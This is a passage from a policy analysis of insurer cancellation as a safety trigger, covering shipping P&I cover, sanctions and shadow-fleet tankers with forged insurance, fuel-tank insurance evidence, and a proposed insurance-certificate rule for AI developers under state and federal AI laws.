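Insurers in other fields are no more forthcoming. When the EPA studied fuel-tank insurance, it asked four major insurers for their claims records, and none supplied data it could analyse. Wisconsin's insurance regulator then surveyed eight companies for the EPA. Three replied, and two of those had no income from this kind of insurance. The EPA had to rely on a Michigan survey that 62 of 556 tank owners had answered. Of the 20 who had made a claim, ten received full payment, three received part and seven received nothing. One reason for refusal was that the owner had broken tank regulations. The sample is too small to generalise from, and it concerns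 refused claims, not cancelled policies.

Even a reliable count of safety cancellations would be hard to interpret. Suppose inspectors find serious defects on 100 ships in a year, and the clubs cancel cover for two. The threat of cancellation is working very well if the other 98 owners repaired their ships on time, but it is mostly a bluff if 40 of them ignored the deadline and kept their cover. The count is two either way, so interpreting it would require knowing how many owners met their deadlines and what happened to those who did not.

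A count would also miss some of the ships that clubs keep out. The London club can refuse any application without explanation, and an owner who expects trouble may leave quietly on 20 February. The rules suggest that a club could carry out the threat within a week at little legal risk, but it may not be willing to lose the premium, especially when eleven other clubs might take the ship.

### Sanctions

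A ship can lose cover because of sanctions even if it is in perfect condition. In 2012, the European Union prohibited its insurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil. Most of the International Group clubs were based in Europe or depended on reinsurance there, so the ban also affected owners from countries that had not joined it. Japan's government had to guarantee tankers' liabilities so that they could keep bringing Iranian crude to Japan.

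After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, International Group clubs also stopped insuring ships owned by Sovcomflot, the Russian state shipping company. From December 2022, insurers in the European Union and Britain could cover shipments of Russian crude to other countries only if the oil sold at or below a price cap. Some tanker owners turned to much weaker insurers.

A shipowner can also lose part of its cover while still insured by its club. Under the London P&I Club's rules, an owner cannot recover any part of a claim that the club fails to collect from reinsurers or other clubs because of sanctions. For example, if reinsurers owe the part of a $150 million claim above $100 million and sanctions prevent them from paying, the owner can recover only $100 million. If the club has already paid the victims in full, the owner must reimburse it for the remaining $50 million. The owner also bears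 the loss if the reinsurers pay into a blocked account that the club cannot use.

### War-risk notices

Reinsurers can also start a withdrawal by cancelling their contracts with the clubs. In December 2022, the reinsurers of the P&I club Britannia gave notice on some of its war-risk cover. Britannia P&I's *Notice of Cancellation in respect of War Risks* (2023) records that the club then gave the affected customers seven days' notice. Their war-risk cover ended on 1 January 2023, and the club reinstated it at the same moment but excluded the conflict in Ukraine and the surrounding region.

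The Gulf notices of March 2026 followed the same pattern but gave only 72 hours' warning. Mertens (2026), in *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business*, told West P&I's customers that its reinsurers had cancelled war-risk cover for Iran and the Gulf. Beveridge (2026) announced an almost identical withdrawal by the UK P&I Club. Both notices took effect at midnight at the end of 3 March and excluded war, seizure, mines, terrorism and similar risks in Iranian waters, the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman.

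The notices did not reach the ordinary cover of shipowners who belong to the clubs.

| Type of cover | Did it lose war risks in the Gulf? |
|---|---|
| Liability cover for companies that charter ships | Yes |
| P&I cover at a fixed premium, for owners outside the mutual system | Yes |
| Extra cover for members that the clubs do not share among themselves | Yes |
| Members' mutual P&I cover | No |
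| The International Group's additional war-risk cover for members, including for passenger liabilities | No, according to Beveridge |
| Cover for members' legal costs in disputes | No, according to Mertens |

A member's tanker could therefore sail to Kuwait on 4 March with its P&I cover and blue cards intact. Its charterer would have lost its own war-risk cover unless the charterer bought that cover back, which the UK Club allowed subject to restrictions. The notices withdrew cover only for certain risks in a certain area, so the affected policies still covered a collision in the Gulf or a war-related loss elsewhere.

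Some owners with fixed-premium insurance rely on their policies to obtain State certificates, but the 72-hour notice period probably did not reduce spill victims' protection, because the 1992 convention's three-month notice rule still applied. Owners are not liable for pollution caused by war, so terrorism was in any case the main risk for which victims might have needed the cover.

For 2026/27, the London P&I Club limits its members' additional war-risk cover to $125 million per event for claims in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, up from $100 million the year before.

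Both episodes show that reinsurers can make several insurers withdraw cover at once, for reasons no single customer can fix. If firms lost their permission to operate whenever they lost cover, a decision by reinsurers could stop a whole industry within days.

### Evidence from fuel tanks

The best evidence that insurers' terms can prevent accidents comes from research on underground fuel tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared three neighbouring states, one of which switched to private insurance.

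Federal rules introduced in the late 1980s required most tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a state fund to provide it. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and fuel taxes paid for the rest. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to insure privately.

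Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks. Yin and colleagues compared 1997 prices from three insurers, one of which would not cover a typical bare steel system from 1975.

The researchers used records of about 236,000 tanks to calculate how often sites leaked before and after the change.

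| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks became rarer everywhere as owners closed or replaced old tanks to meet new federal standards. The effect of private insurance is therefore the extra reduction in Michigan, which was 1.53 leaks per 100 sites a year compared with Illinois. Michigan had about 26,000 sites, so this comes to:

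26,000 × 1.53% ≈ 400 fewer leaks a year, or about 3,200 over eight years.

At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

This calculation assumes that without the switch, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same *number* of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so its rate might have fallen by the same *percentage* instead. It would then have reached 3.50 leaks per 100 sites, and private insurance would have prevented about 2,000 leaks over the eight years. The effect is still large, but its size depends on which assumption is right, and the data can't show that.

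The reduction had two main sources. Michigan and Illinois closed sites at almost the same rate, but the sites that closed in Michigan were more prone to leaks, which accounts for about half the difference between the two states. The other half came from sites that stayed open throughout. The average number of tanks over 20 years old at these sites did not change in Michigan but rose by 31 percent in Illinois. The data included no direct records of maintenance or new equipment at individual sites.

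Privately insured owners may have hidden more leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums by 10 to 20 percent. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because an owner who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and a buyer would normally test the soil before buying the site. A more serious limitation is that only one state switched. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records, but not for any other change in Michigan at the same time. The researchers called for similar studies in the nine states that later closed their funds.

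*Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail* argues that insurers had an advantage over regulators in dealing with tanks, because small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt and agencies cannot monitor every tank. Insurers could also price the risk well from a few easily checked facts, such as a tank's age and whether it had a double wall. A P&I club can set a different rate for each shipowner, but a ship's safety also depends on how well the crew and managers work, which is harder to observe.

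The study mostly measures the effect of price and provides little evidence about the threat of cancellation. It also compares private insurance with a state fund that charged everyone the same, so it does not show whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

### Contrary evidence from China

*New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared firms' behaviour before and after environmental liability insurance was introduced in their region with that of firms elsewhere. This was possible because Chinese regions introduced the insurance at different times. Firms made significantly less effort to treat water pollution after the insurance was introduced. The effect was weaker in regions with strict supervision and among firms with strong environmental awareness.

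This does not necessarily contradict the Michigan result. Michigan's tank owners switched from insurance that did not reward care to insurance that did, whereas the Chinese firms went from bearing their own losses to sharing them with an insurer. Shavell's model predicts both results if the Chinese insurers could not observe, or did not charge for, poor pollution control. However, *Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance of Health Risk and Corporate Environmental Performance* (2022) concludes that the insurance can improve Chinese firms' performance.

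A more recent study, *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026), found evidence of both effects in Shenzhen, where a rule required electroplating and circuit-board manufacturers to insure against pollution. It compared them with other industries in Shenzhen and with firms in a neighbouring city, neither of which had to insure. The rule reduced violations of environmental law by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72 percent.

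Only about half of the manufacturers bought the insurance, but the uninsured ones improved too. They may have done so because they expected to need a policy eventually and knew that past violations would raise its price. However, in an earlier version of the study, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024) found that insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones. They tentatively attributed this to insured firms taking less care, rather than to riskier firms buying more insurance. The benefit of the requirement was about five times as large as this difference.

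### Tanker spills after 1990

Tankers spilled much less oil in US waters after the Oil Pollution Act, but it is very hard to say how much of the improvement came from the insurance requirement. The same law raised liability limits and began to phase out single-hull tankers. It also left states free to impose unlimited liability, and several did. Large tanker spills became rarer in the rest of the world too, where the American certificate did not apply.

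The new certificates may also have changed owners' incentives less than one might expect. Most tanker owners already had P&I cover for oil pollution, so an accident probably cost them about the same as before, although the new guaranties made payment to victims more certain.

Dry cargo ships had staggered deadlines in the 1990s for switching to the new guaranties, so a researcher could test the guaranties' effect by comparing ships that switched early with ships that switched late. The double-hull rule would not affect the comparison, because it applied only to tankers. No such study appears to exist, and the effect might be hard to detect even if the guaranties worked. Ships that need certificates have recently had about 12 incidents a year, so a reduction of one-fifth would mean two or three fewer, which could easily be chance. By comparison, Michigan's fuel tanks had been leaking at more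 than 1,500 sites a year.

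## Ships that sail with false or worthless cover

An insurer's withdrawal stops a dangerous ship only if the owner cannot get another document that officials accept. Some owners can, and the clearest cases are the tankers that carry sanctioned Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil, often called the shadow fleet. Most of these tankers operate outside the mainstream clubs because of sanctions, whatever their condition, but an owner whose club had dropped a ship over a corroded hull could get replacement documents in the same way.

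### Ways around an insurer's refusal

The owner can look for an insurer that asks few questions and a flag state that accepts it. One careless state is enough, because the other members of the 1992 convention must recognise its certificates. Suppose each flag state would spot a worthless insurer nine times out of ten. An insurer that applied to one state would have a 10 percent chance of approval. If it applied to eleven, the chance that at least one would approve it is:

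1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 69 percent.

Ships that want its cover can then move to that state's flag.

An owner can also present papers for insurance that does not exist. After the tanker *Andromeda Star* collided with another ship in March 2024, the Danish authorities were given documents from Gard, one of the largest P&I clubs. Gard told gCaptain that it was not insuring the ship at the time. Because a well-known club can deny the cover, an owner may be safer inventing an insurer. According to Ukrainian intelligence quoted by ArcticToday, the insurer cited for the tanker *Paz* was Seaguard P&I, a German firm that does not appear in German registers. The ship sailed along the Norwegian coast, and Norway took no action.

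Some owners operate ships without a flag state. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO has identified 587 ships flying false flags. Criminals set up fake ship registries with their own websites and forged documents, sometimes in the name of countries that have no international registry. Any State certificate from such a registry is worthless, whoever the insurer is.

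The owner can also choose a route that avoids strict ports. A tanker taking Russian crude from the Baltic to India passes Denmark and Britain but does not have to stop at a port in either.

### How many tankers lack recognised cover

In May 2025, S&P Global counted 940 tankers that had broken sanctions or were at high risk of doing so, and found that 82 percent of them, about 770 ships, had no P&I cover. In April 2024, it had counted 591 such tankers, of which 60 percent, about 355 ships, had no cover. The number without cover had more than doubled in thirteen months. A year later, *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (2026), from PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, put the number of tankers without reliable insurance at over 700. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) estimates that the whole shadow fleet may have about 1,000 ships, or 15 to 20 percent of the world's tankers.

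Some of these ships probably have real insurance. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE 2025) could identify a P&I insurer for only 6.3 percent of 4,539 vessels with no known links to the countries behind the price cap on Russian oil, and for 16.9 percent of those that had carried Russian oil. But some of the other vessels may have insurers that the study did not identify, and an insurer outside the International Group may still pay. The Singapore MPA's list of accepted insurers includes Chinese and Korean clubs that are not in the Group.

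The numbers also depend on how a shadow tanker is defined. According to *Skyggeflåten*, an account by reporters at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK (Espeland, Topdahl and colleagues, 2026), the Kyiv School treats a lack of recognised Western insurance as one mark of a shadow tanker. A fleet selected partly for lacking such insurance will contain many ships that lack it. S&P Global's figure is more informative because the company selected ships by their links to sanctions and then looked at their cover.

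### The *Caroline Bezengi*

In 2026 the shadow tanker *Caroline Bezengi* caused a large oil spill off Oman. The ship, built in 2001, left the Russian port of Novorossiysk in May with about 800,000 barrels of crude for Sikka in India. On 8 June an explosion off Yemen flooded its engine room, according to FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026). The crew abandoned the ship three days later, and it drifted until it hit rocks in an Omani archipelago on 30 June. By 10 August the slick covered about 390 square kilometres, according to Reuters' *Oman Says Massive Oil Spill from Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026).

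Estimates of the clean-up cost range from $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner, a company, had already dissolved, and by September no insurer had come forward.

A genuine blue card would have paid for only part of this. A tanker of this class typically measures around 80,000 gross tons, which gives a limit under the 1992 convention of:

4,510,000 + (75,000 × 631) = SDR 51.8 million, or about $69 million.

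That is between a seventh and a third of the estimated cost. Even a reputable club might have refused to pay. Security sources and Greenpeace have suggested that a limpet mine caused the explosion, which would excuse the owner if the mine was the whole cause of the damage. To use that defence, the club would have had to explain why nobody secured the ship in the three weeks it drifted.

### The Ro Marine forgeries

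Ro Marine, registered in Norway as Romarine AS, claimed to insure hundreds of ships. It had no employees and no licence to sell insurance. It gave its address as the Oslo building of the Norwegian Shipowners' Association, which had no connection with it. Its blue cards were fake, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Sanctions 2025*.

The fraud came to light when an insurance professional in Ghana asked the Norwegian financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, whether a letter apparently showing that it had approved Ro Marine was genuine. *Firm Issued Fake Insurance for Russian Oil Tankers, Norway's FSA Says* (Reuters, 2025) reports that an official there immediately saw that the letter was false. It cited a Norwegian law that does not exist, the stamp was wrong, and the person who had supposedly signed it had never worked there. NRK reporters later traced the signature on Ro Marine's insurance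 papers to a Russian website that offers signatures for download and attributed this one to a doctor.

Eleven flag states listed Ro Marine on their websites as an approved insurer. Barbados learned of the fraud only when NRK called, and its representative then produced a second, differently worded forgery. Chambers names eight states that let ships sail on Ro Marine's cover, including Gabon, Sierra Leone and the Cook Islands. Finnish officials found Ro Marine's papers on 22 ships in four months, and ships also presented its certificates to port authorities in Russia.

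| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Flag states may already have been accepting Ro Marine |
| September 2024 | Finanstilsynet receives the enquiry and recognises the forgery |
| Late January 2025 | Finanstilsynet alerts Norway's sanctions agency |
| 4 March 2025 | Finanstilsynet orders Ro Marine to stop |
| 12 March 2025 | Finland checks the tanker *Achilles*, accepts its Ro Marine papers and lets it continue |
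| 24 March 2025 | Finland and Denmark learn of the fraud from journalists |
| 25 March 2025 | Finanstilsynet publishes a warning |
| 9 May 2025 | Britain imposes sanctions on Ro Marine |

The Norwegian authorities had known about the forgery for about six months before their neighbours heard of it. The foreign ministry admitted that Norway should have warned them earlier. The business also continued for a time after the stop order, as shown by a certificate dated 24 March that the *Captain Kostichev* presented at a Russian port.

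Ro Marine's website had a search page where anyone could enter a ship's name and see whether it was "insured", like those that real P&I clubs run for port officials. The server was in St Petersburg. The reporters copied the underlying list of more than 250 ships and found at least one independent confirmation of Ro Marine's cover for over 100 of them.

Some of the buyers may have been honest. An insurance broker said that Ro Marine had cheated his clients, while another customer said anonymously that he and others knew exactly what they were buying. A reliable public list of insurers would help buyers who were deceived, but not those who just wanted a document to get a ship past an inspector.

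After the reports appeared, flag states banned several dozen ships from sailing, most of them registered in Panama, and required some tankers to find new insurance before continuing. The ships had been sailing with worthless cover, some of them for years, and the bans came within days of the discovery. Norwegian police were still investigating four people in January 2026. Those NRK reached denied wrongdoing or said they did not understand the allegations.

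### Asking passing ships for their papers

In December 2024, twelve northern European countries announced that they would ask suspected shadow tankers for proof of insurance. Their joint statement, published by the Government of Iceland, assigned the task to maritime authorities around the English Channel, the Danish Straits and the Gulf of Finland.

Ships usually reply when governments ask for proof of insurance. By mid-2025, Estonia had received 957 replies to 1,033 requests, or 93 percent, according to Lloyd's List's *More than 90% of shadow fleet ships are producing insurance certificates*. Finland had challenged 1,200 ships and received replies from 95 percent. Britain had challenged 343 and reported that a large majority had replied. But none of the governments would disclose how many of the certificates were credible. The *Achilles* also produced papers, so a high response rate does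 not rule out widespread forgery.

Norway began making similar requests in August 2025 and has since extended the scheme indefinitely, according to Nordic Defence Sector. It asks foreign tankers entering its economic zone for their State certificates and checks each one with the flag state, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Measures against the shadow fleet*. This should expose a forged certificate or a false flag. It would probably not have exposed Ro Marine, because a flag state that had accepted the company would have confirmed the certificate as genuine. Detecting a worthless insurer also requires checking with the regulator in the insurer's home country.

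Governments use the answers mainly to decide which ships to sanction. The tanker *Ksena* ignored a British request in November 2024, and Britain sanctioned it later that month. It was renamed *Ailama* and moved to the Gambian flag. The following summer it was still loading crude at Primorsk in Russia and carrying it through the Channel, this time to India.

### Lists and international guidance

A published list of accepted insurers helps only if someone has investigated the firms on it. A short list, such as Singapore's, lets an officer check a tanker's insurer in a minute, but the eleven flag states that accepted Ro Marine also had published lists.

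The IMO has no ships or inspectors of its own and relies on its member states to apply its guidance. Its resolution A.1192(33) defines the shadow fleet, according to the Norwegian legal database Europalov. The registration guidelines it adopted in April 2026 call for more careful checks by ship registries. The number of falsely flagged ships known to the IMO rose from 529 that month to 587 in November. States may have started reporting more of the cases they find, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the guidelines have failed.

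Direct pressure on individual flag states may have achieved more. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts diplomacy and technical help for weak registries among the most effective measures so far. In August 2025, Panama stopped registering tankers more than 15 years old.

### What a coastal state may do

Ships may pass through another country's territorial sea if they do so harmlessly and without stopping, a right called innocent passage. Beyond 12 nautical miles they have even more freedom. According to the Swedish coast guard (Kustbevakningen) in *Begära information om försäkringar*, a passing ship may refuse to say whether it is insured, and Sweden has no penalty for one that is not. Swedish officials generally cannot stop it, although they may intervene in some cases, such as suspected pollution. Ships that call at a Swedish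 port or pass through the Sound between Sweden and Denmark must report their insurance.

The European Union adopted a rule in April 2025 requiring ships in its waters to provide proof of insurance, according to Espeland and colleagues. Under the Swedish rule that took effect that July, answering is still voluntary, and neither rule appears to let a country detain a passing ship merely for being uninsured. Denmark has focused on places where ships stop. In October 2025 it announced more frequent inspections at Skagen, aimed at older ships (Lin, 2025, *Denmark tightens ship checks at Baltic Sea chokepoint in shadow fleet clampdown*).

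Governments have more power over a ship with a false flag than over one without insurance. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a warship to board a ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. An EU naval force used this power to board the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea on 1 December 2026, and confirmed from the tanker's documents that it was stateless. Irish and Saul (2026) report in *Europe Targets Shadow Fleet Tankers Falsely Flying Cameroon Flag, Sources Say* that European states had already begun boarding tankers that falsely claimed to be registered in Cameroon.

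Sanctions have also led to boardings. In June 2026, British marines and police officers boarded the sanctioned tanker *Smyrtos* in international waters in the Channel and held it at anchor off Portland, according to the Royal Navy (2026). None of these operations appears to have relied on a lack of insurance alone.

### How the tankers adapted

In March 2026 the British prime minister authorised the military to board shadow-fleet ships, but the threat alone did little to deter them. At least 98 sanctioned vessels passed through British waters over the next month, about as many as in each of the three months before, according to a Reuters analysis in Insurance Journal (2026). Britain had not announced any boardings by then.

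Once the boardings began, some tankers seem to have changed their routes. In October 2026, the 20-year-old *Myra* sent a distress call off Northern Ireland in waves almost 10 metres high. Experts quoted in FleetLeaks' *Russian Shadow Fleet Risk* (2026) said shadow tankers were taking this harder route to avoid the Channel. The *Myra* was uninsured and thought to be loaded with fuel, so enforcement meant to keep such ships away from one coast may have increased the risk of a spill on another.

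Other tankers have switched to the Russian flag. A large group carrying Russian oil went through the Channel on 19 and 20 September 2026. *Russian Flag as a Shield* (Robert Lansing Institute, 2026) interprets this as a response to the interceptions. Lloyd's List had also reported tankers with valid flags leaving the Baltic in convoy. A genuine Russian registration removes the suspicion of statelessness that justifies a boarding. It also makes Russia responsible for judging whether the ship's insurance is adequate, although Russia has a strong interest in keeping its oil moving.

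### Would the American certificate stop them?

Ro Marine would have had a harder time in the United States, where it would have needed the Coast Guard's own approval and could not have relied on a lenient flag state's. If the Coast Guard also caught nine out of ten worthless insurers, such an insurer's chance of approval would be 10 percent instead of 69 percent. A forged certificate would also be of little use, because an official can check the ship against the Coast Guard's published list.

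An operator might still submit a forged guaranty in the name of an approved insurer. But so few insurers back the certificates that the Coast Guard could check most doubtful forms by asking one of four firms. The bigger risk is probably that the Coast Guard approves a financially weak insurer, since it has no minimum capital requirement to apply.

No published evidence appears to show that ships evade the American rules less often. The Coast Guard does not seem to report how many forged guaranties it finds, and few shadow tankers have reason to call at American ports. The United States banned imports of Russian oil in March 2022, and a sanctioned tanker that entered an American port would risk seizure even if it was well insured. The lack of known cases may therefore be due more to where these ships trade than to how well the certificates work.

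A fairer test would take ordinary cargo ships from lightly supervised registries that call both in the United States and in countries that apply the conventions, and compare how often they had worthless cover in each place. The American scheme also has the same geographical weakness as the European ones. A tanker that crosses the outer part of the American economic zone between two foreign ports, without transferring US-bound oil, does not appear to need a certificate.

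### When a cancellation trigger holds

Insurer cancellation is hard to evade as a trigger if the authority that controls access also decides which insurers to accept, and accepts only a few. It can then investigate each insurer properly and more easily spot an unfamiliar name on a certificate. However, a short list also allows a few insurers to shut out an owner for a bad reason. The trigger works better against scattered bad ships than against a whole trade. When sanctions cut hundreds of tankers off from the mainstream clubs at about the same time, their owners together had enough business to support other insurers, registries and forgers. A single owner dropped over a corroded hull would have much less business to offer, although it can now use the insurers, registries and forgers that emerged because of sanctions.

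Port officials also need to be able to check quickly whether cover is still in force, using a record that neither the shipowner nor the insurer controls. Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, recognised the Ro Marine letter as a fake at a glance, but the Finnish inspectors had no access to its information. Britain's *List of withdrawn certificates still in circulation* dealt with a related problem, genuine certificates that had outlived their insurance. An up-to-date register could catch both, provided that someone removed a discredited insurer's ships as soon as the fraud became known.

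Finally, an insurance check works only if the operator needs to pass it and the authority running it wants to keep uninsured ships out. The *Caroline Bezengi* needed only a Russian port to load and an Indian one to unload, so no European inspection could have stopped it from sailing. Russian ports did ask tankers for insurance certificates, but they accepted Ro Marine's. Flag registration can also serve as a check, since a ship without a flag can be boarded on the high seas, and Panama's sailing bans show how quickly a flag state can act. But an owner who loses one flag can apply for another or use a fake one, whereas a ship with a cargo for Houston has to enter an American port.

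## How a cancellation rule for AI developers could work

A shipowner fears losing its guarantor because the law bars ships without a certificate from port. A similar rule for AI developers would require them to hold a permission that could be revoked, and American law has almost nothing like that. Three states regulate developers' safety frameworks, but none requires insurance. The closest thing to a permission is a form that two of those states will require from January 2027.

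### State laws on safety frameworks

California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's applies in stages from 2027 to 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

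California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model does). The law sets no minimum standard for any topic. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't need anyone's approval. New York and Illinois have almost the same rules.

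A developer breaks the law if it skips a test its framework requires, but not if it first deletes the test from the framework. California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest company these laws cover earns $1 million in less than a day. In each state, only the attorney general can sue.

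From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that left the Senate, the auditor must describe any material departure from the Act's requirements, which include following the framework. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An insurer could use these reports but probably could not write them, because the Act excludes auditors with a financial interest in the developer, and a firm that would have to pay for the developer's accidents presumably has one.

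### A form that works like a permission

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed. The Illinois text contains the same ban.

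A developer can comply with this ban by filling in a form honestly. Nothing in the Act lets officials reject or revoke a statement because a model is unsafe. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a developer operating without a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs, and the state must hold a hearing first. A ship operator without a certificate risks a penalty of up to $59,114 a day and may lose the ship.

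Still, New York already has several of the parts a cancellation trigger needs. The office that will receive the statements belongs to the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. That department also supervises insurance companies, so it could assess both a developer's certificate and the insurer's finances. The office decides what information the statements must contain, so even without new legislation it could perhaps ask developers to name their insurer and report any cancellation. Its rulemaking power mainly concerns reporting and publication, so it probably could not require developers to carry insurance.

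### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Three major proposals would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The stated purpose of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. It would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also create a public federal registry of large developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic has given lawmakers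 its own draft, which Ghaffary (2026) describes in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*.

| Law or proposal | What could stop a developer |
|---|---|
| California's law | Nothing in the framework rules |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | Lack of a current disclosure statement |
| MONITOR Act | Refusal of approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act and revised FRONTIER Act | A government decision to block a dangerous model |
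| Anthropic's draft | A government decision to block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage |
| Earlier Obernolte–Trahan draft | A court order, after a private verifier finds a product too dangerous to release |

None of these proposals appears to require insurance. The earlier Obernolte–Trahan draft comes closest to a private trigger, because licensed private firms would monitor the most powerful models. But according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a firm's finding would only allow an attorney general to ask a court to block the product. Under the shipping rules, an insurer's cancellation notice takes effect without an attorney general or a court.

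The government has also controlled a release without a statute. In 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. A developer cannot tell in advance what would lead the government to revoke an informal permission like this, so an insurer's withdrawal could not reliably end the permission.

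A cancellation rule would also need settled liability law, which AI lacks. The Trump administration says it prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that courts have few precedents on who must pay when an AI agent does harm, and that it is unsettled whether the developer or the user is responsible. Oil certificates rest on strict liability. Without a comparable rule for AI, a guarantor could promise $1 billion and owe victims nothing if their claims against the developer failed. A bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers.

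### How trucking companies lose their authority

Trucking is a closer model for a rule about companies, because an American trucking company needs one federal registration for its whole fleet, while a COFR applies to one ship.

A company that carries other people's freight across state lines must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Its insurer must file proof of liability cover with the agency under Part 387 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The minimum is $750,000 for ordinary freight in larger trucks and $5 million for the most dangerous cargoes. The insurer can cancel this filing on 30 days' notice, counted from the day the agency receives the notice. If no insurer files a replacement, the company may lose its operating authority. In section 13906 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, Congress directed the government to require enough notice of cancellation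 that it can revoke a registration promptly once the cover ends.

The insurer cannot refuse to pay members of the public on the grounds that the trucking company breached its policy. A standard addition to the policy requires the insurer to pay court judgments for negligence involving any of the company's trucks, including trucks the policy does not list. The insurer can then recover the money from the company. Victims must first win a judgment against the trucking company, whereas spill victims can claim directly from a ship's guarantor.

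Because the insurance is tied to the company, a developer under a similar rule could not escape it by renaming a model. The trucking agency also publishes each company's insurer and any pending cancellation, so customers can check before they hire. The Coast Guard does not have to publish insurers' names or pending cancellations.

Some trucking companies that lose their operating authority register again under another name, and regulators call them chameleon carriers. An AI developer with large data centres and well-known products would find this much harder, although it might transfer a model to an affiliate. More importantly, a trucking company's customers can usually hire another carrier, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and millions of people may depend on each.

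### A design for an AI certificate

The rule described below is a design exercise that combines parts of the shipping, trucking and state AI rules. No legislature appears to have proposed it.

One firm would both insure the developer and guarantee payment to victims, as under the shipping conventions, so the firm that set the safety conditions could end the certificate itself. If victims claimed against it, the firm could rely only on the developer's own defences, the developer's wilful misconduct and the limit of the guarantee.

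The certificate could cover a company, a model or a training run. Certifying training runs would catch danger earliest, which matters because a model can do harm before its release if thieves steal it or the developer uses it internally. But nobody knows before training exactly how capable a model will be, so an insurer would have little to assess.

Certifying each model separately would let an insurer stop covering a dangerous model and keep covering the rest. But developers modify their models constantly, and under the state laws, each developer's own framework describes when a modification is large enough to require new disclosures. If the certificate used the same test, a developer might avoid needing a new certificate by calling a new model an update. Certifying the company would avoid this problem, but a dispute over one model could then shut down every product.

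The design gives each company one certificate that lists its models. The insurer can withdraw from the whole company or from a single model. The insurer's promise to pay victims covers every model the company runs, listed or not, just as a trucking insurer's promise covers unlisted trucks.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what a developer may not do without a certificate. They could ban new releases, the sale of access to existing models, or large-scale computing. Officials can check a tanker's certificate when it stops at a port to unload, but a developer can release a model from its own servers without any such check. Data-centre operators could refuse large training jobs from customers without a certificate, but a developer that owns its data centres would be checking itself. Checks would be easier for cloud companies that resell access to other firms' models, since they could look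 those firms up in a public register.

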